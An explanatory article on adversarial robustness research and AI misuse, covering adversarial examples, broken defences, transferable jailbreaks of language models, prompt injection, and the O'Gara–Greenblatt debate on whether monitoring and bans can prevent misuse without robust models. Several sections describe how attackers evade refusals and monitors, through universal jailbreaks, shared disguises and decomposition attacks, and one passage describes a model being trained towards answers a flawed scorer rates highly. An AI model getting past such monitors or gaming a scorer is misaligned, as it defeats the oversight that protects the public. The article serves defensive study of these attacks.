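# Adversarial robustness research as a route into AI safety, and its bearing on the misuse of AI

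## What is adversarial robustness, and what does it have to do with misuse?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep behaving as its developers intend when an attacker chooses its inputs. Research on it developed around spam filters and image classifiers, and now also covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, and a person who still wants that help has a strong motive to look for a wording that gets past the refusal. Such attempts connect robustness to misuse, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Robustness researchers spent most of the 2010s on photographs and handwritten digits, but these attempts have made their field one of the ways into AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from doing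 serious damage.

### Attackers and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen so that a model makes a mistake it would not make on ordinary inputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that an input counts as adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whether or not it has any special property. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an input made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly, and some of the field's disagreements come from switching between the two senses.

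A system can only be robust against particular kinds of attacker, and a threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. A spammer, for example, wants only one kind of error, which is for the filter to let junk through. He does not know the filter's internals but can send test messages to his own account, and he will give up once the effort costs more than the advertising earns. If any of these conditions changes, an adequate filter may become useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also matters for interpreting attack success rates, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates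 between attacks with different goals or powers.

Researchers usually classify attackers by how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), and can calculate how any change to the input will change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box attacker, whose access falls between these two, and a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access. It also defines attackers by their computing effort and the size of the change they are permitted to make.

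Anyone who attacks an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, is in the white-box position. The user of a commercial chatbot is normally in the black-box position, which is weaker but still workable. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that such an attacker can study the refusals, revise the prompt and practise on a substitute model.

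Researchers often test defences against a white-box attacker, even when real attackers would know less. The reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Under this principle, designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works, and they keep secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key.

An adaptive attack is one designed to beat a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Running older attack programs against a new defence does not count, because their makers tuned them to beat other defences. Carlini and colleagues think a test without adaptive attacks has very little value, and the field's record (below) is the best argument for their view.

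### Why a chosen change beats a random one

A toy spam filter shows how much more damage an attacker can do than random noise. The filter is a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the message "spam" if the total is above zero and "not spam" if it is below. Suppose it has 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain junk message scores 2, comfortably on the spam side.

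The spammer may now change each feature by at most 0.05. He lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each change takes only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 off the score, but a thousand of them take off 5. The score falls from 2 to −3, and the message goes through.

If he instead tosses a coin to choose the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel out, and their total is typically 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The score stays close to 2. Flipping the answer would take a total more than twelve times the typical size, which no realistic amount of random testing would produce.

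*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the attacker's shift equals the change per feature, times the average size of a weight, times the number of features. The attacker's shift therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. The same effect appears in real data. A simple classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but when Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

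The spammer used the sign of every weight, which is white-box knowledge, but he could have managed with less. If he gets a share *p* of the signs right, the shift is 5 × (2*p* − 1), which equals the margin of 2 when *p* is 70%. He could therefore plan the attack on a substitute filter, and it would work if that filter agreed with the real one on three signs in four. This is a simplified example of transfer, where an attack built on one model also works on another.

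It is less clear how far the toy example applies to deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern AI. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail because they too are nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. The explanation is therefore doubtful for deep networks, but researchers have directly measured the gap between the effects of chosen and random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and still got 51% accuracy. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

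Ordinary testing provides little evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for that case. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) advises against treating evidence of resistance to random corruption as evidence of resistance to an adaptive adversary.

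### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a model's average error small. Robust training looks for parameters that keep the error small after an attacker has done his worst. The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

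The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come, roughly "the images the model will meet".
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the developer controls.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes open to him.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong.
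- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs.

For each input, the attacker picks the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that does the most damage (the max). The developer then picks the parameters that minimize the average damage (the min). In the spam example, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change of at most 0.05 per feature, and the worst of them shifts the score by 5. A developer who trains against it needs junk mail to score above 5 instead of above 0, or needs smaller weights to reduce the shift.

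The inner problem is generally too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so developers search for a damaging change at each step of training and teach the model the right answer for it, a method called adversarial training. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training the same kind of network on random noise left the rate at 86% or higher. Mądry and colleagues used stronger attacks and larger networks, and got 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

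Even a perfect solution would cover only the changes in $\mathcal{S}$, which formalizes the threat model. A model may be very robust to those changes and have no robustness to any others. Researchers also have to be able to specify $\mathcal{S}$, which was easy for pixels but has turned out to be very hard for language.

### The record of broken defences

The term "adversarial example" dates from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They took photographs that a leading image classifier had identified correctly and altered them so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier then identified all of them as "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate data, so the problem was not limited to one network.

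Many defences followed, and most did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year, all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven made it hard for the usual attack programs to work out which way to change the input, but did not remove the model's mistakes. Attacks designed to exploit this weakness defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's inventors had set. Used on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, almost exactly what they had reported.

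The field learned from this to some extent, and inventors began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Then, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences from the main conferences. Most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences. Part of the trouble is that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none, which is hard to do honestly for something one has just spent months building. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described robustness to small image changes as largely unsolved.

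Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection, that much of this contest had little to do with security. In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make his changes invisible, and found no compelling example. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to crash can knock over a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. He does not need to alter the sign subtly, as in the example papers often cited. Spammers and malware authors do not care how different their product looks from an earlier version, as long as it still delivers the advertisement or infects the machine.

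They also pointed to the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes for a mistake. Many defences against small changes raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack more likely to succeed. They also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by altering only unimportant pixels in the background, with no limit on how visible the changes were, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

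Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with part of it. He thought the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them and use them again. A year later, he and colleagues including Carlini and Athalye defended the small-change game as an exercise. They argued that doing well at it does not prove a system is safe, but that a system that fails will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Gilmer and colleagues said, since a good score still leaves open whether a spam filter or a face scanner will hold up in use.

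### What changed with language models

Language models have obvious real attackers, but the field's tidy mathematics doesn't fit the problem they pose. A chatbot user can type anything and has no starting image to stay close to, and a dangerous answer is still a concern even if it took a very long or strange request to get it. Unlike a classifier, which fails by giving a wrong label, a language model may fail by giving an answer that is correct, useful and harmful.

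A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. A safeguard here is any measure that limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filters, and rules about who gets access. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Xu and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful when the model would normally refuse a harmful request, but a judge decides that its answer to a disguised version serves the original request's purpose. The judge compares the answer with the original request because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

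This definition is less precise than the min-max formula in two ways. Nobody can write down a useful $\mathcal{S}$, because every possible text belongs to it. And the loss $L$, which used to require only checking a label, now requires a judgement about harm, which Rando and colleagues say has no formal definition. For example, a model that repeats a dangerous text the user has just pasted in has revealed nothing new. Non-experts also have trouble telling whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Automatic search is harder too, because text is made of separate symbols that cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can. In 2025 Rando and colleagues found that skilled people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs.

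They also record the counterargument that a chatbot's goal sounds simpler than an image classifier's. The classifier has to label every image correctly, which includes recognizing guacamole and never mistaking a cat for it, while the chatbot only has to avoid producing certain things, whatever the context. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many forms, so "never" remains hard to define and check. The simpler goal does allow measures that an image classifier could not use, such as a separate model that checks the answer before the user sees it.

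In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* brought adversarial robustness research together with the problem of AI misuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues used full white-box access to openly available models to develop adversarial prompts, then tried them on commercial models whose parameters they had never seen. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to 46.9% of the attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did so for 2.1%. The companies blocked the prompts in the paper, but the method could produce practically any number of new ones.

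Both models are long out of date, and current safeguards call for separate measurement. But the result showed that transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had found among small image networks ten years earlier, also worked on language models that the public was using. Keeping the parameters secret was not enough to keep white-box methods out. The distance between 46.9% and 2.1% deserves as much attention, though. Two commercial products of the same year, facing the same attack, differed by a factor of more than twenty, so vulnerability to a given attack was never simply a fixed property of the technology. (The 2.1% says nothing about how Claude 2 would have done against an attack aimed at Claude 2.)

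### Who the adversary is

Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish between misuse, accidents and misalignment. The word "robustness" is used in discussions of all three, but the adversary differs, and in some cases there isn't one.

If the wind blows over a stop sign and a self-driving car drives through the junction, that is an accident. No adversary chose the input, so it makes sense to ask how often such accidents happen. Their frequency is no longer informative if a vandal knocks the sign over, because he will choose the worst junction he can find.

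In misuse, the adversary is a person who wants to do harm, and in the central case that person is the user. The user types the jailbreak and reads the answer, and the victims are usually people outside the conversation. The developer is therefore defending against its own customer, which is commercially uncomfortable but gives it some leverage, because the attacker needs an account and may lose it. Gilmer and colleagues noted the same thing about social media sites, which can ban a user at the first forbidden upload and so prevent the long series of attempts that many attacks depend on.

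In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is innocent here and often the victim, for instance when an assistant with access to his mailbox sends private messages to a stranger. Success is easier to judge than with a jailbreak, since the assistant either sent the email or did not, but the attacker often cannot see what the model did in between. Vetting customers may help against jailbreaks, but it does not protect an honest customer whose assistant opens a web page containing an injection. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also fails when the injection asks for something that would be proper if the user had asked for it.

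In misalignment, the AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, without any malicious user. The system itself is the adversary, if the word fits, and it may exploit other models. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that many plans for training and checking a powerful model rely on helper models, such as one that scores its answers. If the helper has adversarial examples, meaning bad answers that it scores highly, then training for high scores pushes the main model towards them. This requires no plotting by the main model, since, as FAR.AI points out, the "adversary" may in practice be just gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time during training.

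## Must a model be robust before its misuse can be prevented?

A company that cannot prevent jailbreaks may still be able to prevent misuse by monitoring what users ask for and closing the accounts of those who use jailbreaks. If this works well, misuse is a weaker reason to worry about robustness than the record of broken defences suggests. Two AI safety researchers debated this in the winter of 2023–24. Aidan O'Gara wanted many more people to work on making models refuse dangerous requests reliably. Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with almost everything O'Gara wrote, but thought a company could prevent the worst misuse with models no more robust than those of 2023, as long as it monitored its customers closely.

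Much of the disagreement turns on a few numbers, which come out very differently depending on what one assumes about the attackers.

### O'Gara's argument

O'Gara began by claiming that misuse could lead to catastrophe, through cyberattacks, mass persuasion or, most plausibly in his view, biological terrorism. He did not think the models of 2023 could enable such a catastrophe. Students in an MIT class had used a jailbreak to get an hour's worth of advice about pandemic pathogens from chatbots, but O'Gara granted that the models still lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook. He relied instead on a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had told the US Congress that models might be able to fill in the missing steps within two or three years.

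The second step in his argument was that models did not reliably refuse. Besides the attack by Zou and colleagues, he cited one by Shah and colleagues (2023), which raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. The same prompts worked 61% of the time on Claude 2, which had withstood nearly all the attempts by Zou and colleagues.

Third, he expected the problem to stay hard. The history of broken defences supported his view, as did Redwood Research's own attempt to train a system that would never continue a story in a way that injured someone. The system used a classifier to check each continuation, but failures still turned up in random samples. After the paper came out, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies gruesomely but which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

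O'Gara's last step was to argue that progress is still possible. Adversarial training had helped to some extent, and he thought researchers had made the problem harder than necessary by studying unrealistic threat models. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor suspicious activity, block malicious users and adapt to new attacks, but the standard research setup gives the developer of an image classifier none of these options. He also pointed out that most people cannot devise new attacks, so a defence that stops only some attackers is still worth having.

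According to O'Gara, the argument matters only if closed models have more dangerous capabilities than open-weight ones, since anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to cause harm. It also requires that malicious people can get access to the closed models. He wanted other safeguards alongside robustness. Developers could remove hazardous material from the training data, governments could make companies legally liable, and societies could improve their biosecurity and cybersecurity.

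### Greenblatt's alternative

Greenblatt replied in a comment in December 2023 and expanded it the next month into a post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024). He pictures a small group of would-be bioterrorists who are not top experts. They would probably get stuck without AI, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did, but with it they could get many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He therefore assumes that they need at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

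In Greenblatt's plan, the company first leaves the relevant biology out of the main model's training data. Customers who need biology use a second model, trained on the missing material, which costs perhaps five times as much. To use it, they must show a passport or similar proof of identity, which banks call a "know your customer" check. The company also trains the second model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt does not think the plan depends much on this training.

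Several monitors, which are separate models that read queries, answers or both, then score the traffic for suspicion. Greenblatt wants the monitors to differ so that one prompt is unlikely to fool them all. One might be weaker than the guarded model, another might see only the answer, and another might read a paraphrase. Biologists read whatever the monitors rate as most suspicious, perhaps the top 1%. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and informs the FBI. It also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

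Banning an attacker's account matters because it takes away the chance to practice, as Gilmer and colleagues noted about social media sites. Greenblatt wants attackers to learn that an attempt has failed only when they lose their accounts. He therefore sees a drawback in immediately refusing mildly suspicious queries, since each refusal shows attackers what raises suspicion.

An attacker can still practise elsewhere, such as on a home-made copy of the system built from open-weight models, and hope that what works there also works on the real system. Greenblatt allows for this in his proposed test, in which biologists and language-model experts try to get answers to about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. They know the system's general design and may practise on such a copy first. The system passes if they would almost certainly have been banned before finishing.

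### Why cybercrime gets a looser standard

Biology is the hard case in this plan because a few hundred queries from one group could be enough for a catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks cybercrime is different because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better than they are, it does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, which takes many queries. He guesses that a company could keep the damage under $100 million by letting no more than 100,000 cybercrime queries through.

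This permits weaker measures, which helps because a company can hardly remove programming ability from its main model or ask every customer for a passport. Greenblatt suggests running cheap monitors on everything, running expensive ones on a sample and on anything that looks suspicious, and having people review perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. The company would also estimate the total number of criminal queries and tighten access if the total rose too high. Suppose the limit is 100,000 criminal queries, the company believes its monitor catches 5% of them, and reviewers confirm 500. The company would estimate that customers have sent about 10,000. But if skilled criminals have reduced the detection rate to 0.5%, the actual total is about 100,000, and the company has reached the limit without knowing it.

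The limit implies damage of about $1,000 per query, a figure Greenblatt offers as a supposition. The limit also dates from a time when a query usually returned a passage of text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies agents, language models that run in a loop and use tools such as email and code execution. An agent may do hours of work on a single instruction, so the number of queries has become a poorer guide to the amount of harm.

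### How unreliable can a monitor be?

Greenblatt's best argument is that a monitor may miss nearly everything and still stop nearly everyone. The company has to catch an attacker only once, while the attacker has to get past the monitor every time. If the monitor detects each dangerous query with probability *d*, and an attacker needs *n* of them, then

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1-(1-d)^n$$

In his example, a competent adversary needs to send 100 dangerous queries, and the monitor detects 5% of such queries. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%, so the company catches 99.4% of such attackers before they finish.

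The result depends heavily on *n*. The same monitor catches only 40% of attackers who need ten queries. The table gives the formula's results for other cases and the detection rate a company would need to catch 99% of attackers.

| Queries the attacker needs | Caught if the monitor detects 5% | Caught if it detects 1% | Detection rate needed to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 37% |
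| 30 | 79% | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 4.5% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 95% | 1.5% |

Commercial monitors' test scores don't show whether they clear these bars. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) tested monitors then on the market and criticizes them because none detected more than 80% of misuse in every category. Detecting 80% would be far more than is needed here, but Greenblatt's 5% applies to someone competent who is trying to avoid detection, and to a monitor that flags only one harmless query in a thousand. A score on a fixed set of test prompts doesn't establish that either condition was met.

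The number of queries a real attacker would need is uncertain, and Greenblatt says in a footnote that this might be a crux. If a model occasionally gives a really good answer, or points to exactly the right source, between one and 30 queries could be dangerous, though he doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much. A commenter on his post expected the problem to arrive with models that outperform human experts, because such a model might make real progress on a very broad question at the first attempt. It would also attract governments, which have no need to attack a model that knows only what their own scientists know. Greenblatt conceded the point but thought AI might have transformed the world by then anyway. He was still worried about narrow tools for designing drugs or viruses, but hoped that a human could screen every request to them.

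Under the same post, Greenblatt proposed measuring how much models help by having biology undergraduates do laboratory projects with or without them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a similar trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other half had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

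Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the trial's 39 sessions. This fits Greenblatt's picture of long consultations better than that of one brilliant answer, but it doesn't establish the value of *n* he needs. Participants could ask as much as they liked, so the trial recorded how many questions they chose to send, not how many they needed. Many of those questions must also have concerned routine skills such as growing cells, which thousands of honest laboratories practise. Such questions wouldn't give an attacker away to a monitor, so *n* shouldn't include them. The models also date from mid-2025, and a better one might get a novice further in fewer exchanges.

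The formula also treats the first detection as the end of the attempt, which is true only if the ban holds. An attacker who keeps his notes and can easily open new accounts would get through his 100 queries with about five bans. The passport check prevents this, so the plan depends on it at least as much as on the monitors. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) goes further, proposing that only verified users should receive answers that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

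### Many attackers, and attackers who share a method

Even catching 99.4% of attackers may not be enough if many people try. If 200 attackers each need 100 queries, about 1.2 of them would succeed on average, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one would. Greenblatt raised this objection himself and answers that the company should react to what it catches. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into bioweapons attempts with the company's models, the company would either shut down the biology service or make it substantially more reliable.

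This helps a lot if the attackers come one after another. Suppose the company closes the service as soon as it catches a fourth person. Someone gets through before the closure only if the monitor misses at least one of the first four attackers, and the chance of that is about 2%.

All of these figures assume that detections are independent from one query to the next. Real monitors' detections are correlated, because a disguise that gets one query past a monitor will probably work for the next query too. Attackers can also share disguises that work.

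Suppose that 10% of attackers have a method that always fools the monitor, while the other 90% face the same 5% risk of being caught on each query as before. The company catches none of the first group and 99.4% of the second, so its overall catch rate falls to about 89%. About 21 of 200 attackers now succeed, up from 1.2. The catch rate can never exceed 90%, even if each attacker needs 10,000 queries, so needing more queries no longer puts attackers at a disadvantage. Closing the service after the fourth catch also helps less, because the chance that someone gets through first rises from 2% to about 36%.

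The company could easily overlook this, because the average detection rate per query across all attackers falls only from 5% to 4.5%. If the company used 4.5% in the formula, it would get a catch rate of 99% and expect about two of the 200 attackers to succeed, instead of 21.

Universal jailbreaks matter so much for misuse because an attacker who has to find a new trick for every question risks being caught each time, and, as Greenblatt says, those risks add up. With a universal jailbreak, he takes the risk once, or not at all if he got the method from someone else. To defeat Greenblatt's plan, the method must get past the model's refusals and every monitor, which is a good deal harder than fooling the model alone. How much harder depends on whether the monitors make different mistakes. Attacks can transfer between models, which is a reason to expect some overlap. O'Gara also cited *Ensembles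 of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He and colleagues, 2017), which describes adaptive attacks that beat three combined defences. Greenblatt replied to evidence of this sort that the attackers had probably been able to practise against the defence, which his plan is meant to prevent.

An attacker may also avoid sending any single suspicious query by using a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Each query may then no longer carry a 5% risk of being caught, and a monitor has to judge the conversation as a whole. Greenblatt did suggest showing monitors some of a user's earlier queries. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations, including some decomposition attacks. The best approach judged what the agent was doing at each step, and it ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one about 95%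 of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. A late alarm can still lead to a prosecution, though Greenblatt's 99.4% includes only attackers caught before they finish.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, develop a related argument in which the safeguards cost the attacker time. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. A separate team estimates how much time a ban costs, including the trouble of getting round the identity check. The developer then applies this equation:

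$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time he needs to get all *r* requests past the safeguards. The two *p*'s are his chances of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without (pre). Without safeguards, a novice making 100 requests at five a day would need 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, he reaches the same chance of success only after 60, and by then many people would have given up. The developer estimates how many would give up from experts' judgements of how long such people persist.

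This model also assumes that attempts are independent, but Clymer and colleagues separately simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need time to use what they learn. A developer who can fix or restrict the service within one month would therefore be in time. They describe all of this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that such a case is difficult to make where a few requests can do significant harm. Greenblatt concedes the same weakness in a footnote.

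### Ten dangerous queries in a million

The discussion so far has left out false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor has Greenblatt's settings, a 5% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. It would flag about 1,000 harmless queries a day and catch, on average, one dangerous query every two days. A reviewer would read about 2,000 false alarms for every real case.

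Overlooking this effect and expecting most alarms to be real because the detector seems accurate is called the base-rate fallacy. The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is about 0.05% in this example. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous queries that it flags. O'Gara confused the two when he summarized Greenblatt's proposal. He correctly wrote that the monitor had to identify at least 5% of dangerous queries, but labelled this "5% precision". At these settings, the precision would equal the detection rate only if about one query in a thousand were dangerous, a hundred times as many as in the example.

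The monitor's precision therefore depends heavily on how common misuse is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, uses an estimate that about 8% of real queries to language models are malicious. At that rate, more than 80% of the monitor's alarms would be real. But the 8% covers malicious queries of all kinds, and requests for help with a biological weapon are surely far rarer. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor detects at a fixed false positive rate, which a company can set according to how many alarms its staff can handle. They allow false alarms on 10% of harmless conversations, a much looser limit than Greenblatt's 0.1% of queries, so their results cannot be put directly into his formula.

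The separate biology service also raises the base rate of dangerous queries, a benefit Greenblatt does not spell out. If the ten dangerous queries arrive among 10,000 biology queries instead of a million queries of every kind, the monitor raises about ten false alarms a day and still catches half a dangerous query a day on average. Reviewers can manage that many alarms, even though the monitor is no more accurate than before.

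False positives burden honest biologists. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a customer who sends 100 harmless queries has nearly a one in ten chance that a reviewer will read at least one of them. A ban should follow only if the reviewer finds something wrong, but reviewers make mistakes. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a student of vaccine design who mistakenly loses access and moves to a competitor with looser rules, and feared that losing customers this way would give companies a reason to overlook risks.

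### The cost of human review

O'Gara answered that Greenblatt's plan still relies on automated monitors, and that it becomes more expensive or less effective if attackers can fool them. To show the value of robust monitors, he estimated the cost of having people read every query instead. If a ChatGPT Plus subscriber sends ten queries a day and each takes 15 seconds to review, the reviewing takes an hour and a quarter a month. That would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, when the subscription itself was $20 a month. He also estimated that reading every Google Search query at a cent apiece would cost about $30 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of the profit he attributed to the service.

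He concluded that full human review was affordable but that many companies would refuse to pay for it. Reliable monitors could cut the cost by 90% or 99%, because people would not have to read the queries the monitors cleared. He thought unreliable monitors could not save much money without letting more misuse through.

Greenblatt disagreed with this last step, and the formula supports him. If a company reads only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, O'Gara's $6.25 drops to less than a cent. The company will miss most of the dangerous queries, but it can still catch attackers as long as each has to send many and the misses are independent.

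O'Gara's figures, however, are for a low-paid reader glancing at each query, while Greenblatt wants experts to examine the queries carefully. Suppose a biologist who earns $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged query. Reviewing 0.1% of a subscriber's 300 monthly queries then costs $5 a month, almost as much as having someone skim all 300 at O'Gara's lowest wage. The 1,000 daily alarms in the earlier example would keep about 20 such experts busy full time. Greenblatt's higher price for the biology service is partly meant to pay for this expert review.

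The experts also have to recognize the dangerous queries that reach them. If they wrongly clear half of these, the effective detection rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 queries falls from 99.4% to 92%. The automated part has meanwhile become cheap. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a set of safety classifiers that adds about 1% to Anthropic's computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous version.

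### What the two still dispute

By the end of the exchange, O'Gara and Greenblatt disagreed considerably less. O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might be fairly effective and cheap. Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, but still thought a company could do without them.

O'Gara and Greenblatt differ on how much margin to leave. O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably have met Greenblatt's requirement as a monitor, but he expected defence to become harder. He worried in particular about models that accept images, since it is easier to attack a model through images than through text, and he imagined attacks that get past monitors more than 95% of the time. The detection rate would then fall below the 5% in Greenblatt's example, and at 1% the company would catch only 63% of attackers who need 100 queries. Greenblatt answered that in biology the dangerous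 output is usually text, so some monitors could ignore the images and read only the answer.

Greenblatt seems to be right that a model does not have to be robust if an attack takes many recognizable queries and bans hold. But his plan needs a set of monitors that no single method can reliably fool, and building such a set is a problem in adversarial robustness. This problem is easier than O'Gara's, since the monitors can miss most individual queries and the attacker gets little practice against them. Neither argument covers open-weight models, which attackers can run without going through a company.

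O'Gara and Greenblatt both wanted experiments, because in 2023 nobody had publicly built or tested the whole arrangement. O'Gara proposed simulating a company that receives a trillion queries, 100 of them malicious, and has a limited budget for human review. Greenblatt said he would be proved wrong if a red team with realistic resources kept succeeding whatever countermeasures the defenders tried.

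## How do the safeguards against misuse work?

Greenblatt's plan was only a proposal in early 2024. By June 2026 Anthropic was selling a model, Claude Fable 5, with similar safeguards. Automated monitors checked all traffic, and the company planned a separate service for vetted biologists. Access rules determine who may send a request. A classifier then checks the request, the model may refuse it, and a classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Afterwards the company can search stored traffic for signs of an attacker. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Every layer has weaknesses, and the developer relies on attackers not getting past all the layers at once.

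### Access rules

Under access rules, which need no training data, a company decides which customers may use which capabilities and verifies their identities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was available only to vetted partners that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, went on general sale.

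Such rules exclude many honest people. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. Measures that remove a capability tend to block more legitimate use than measures that deal with its harmful results, because they act before anyone knows what a user intends. Anderljung and Hazell would still accept fairly blunt restrictions where the possible harm is severe and the other measures are weak on their own.

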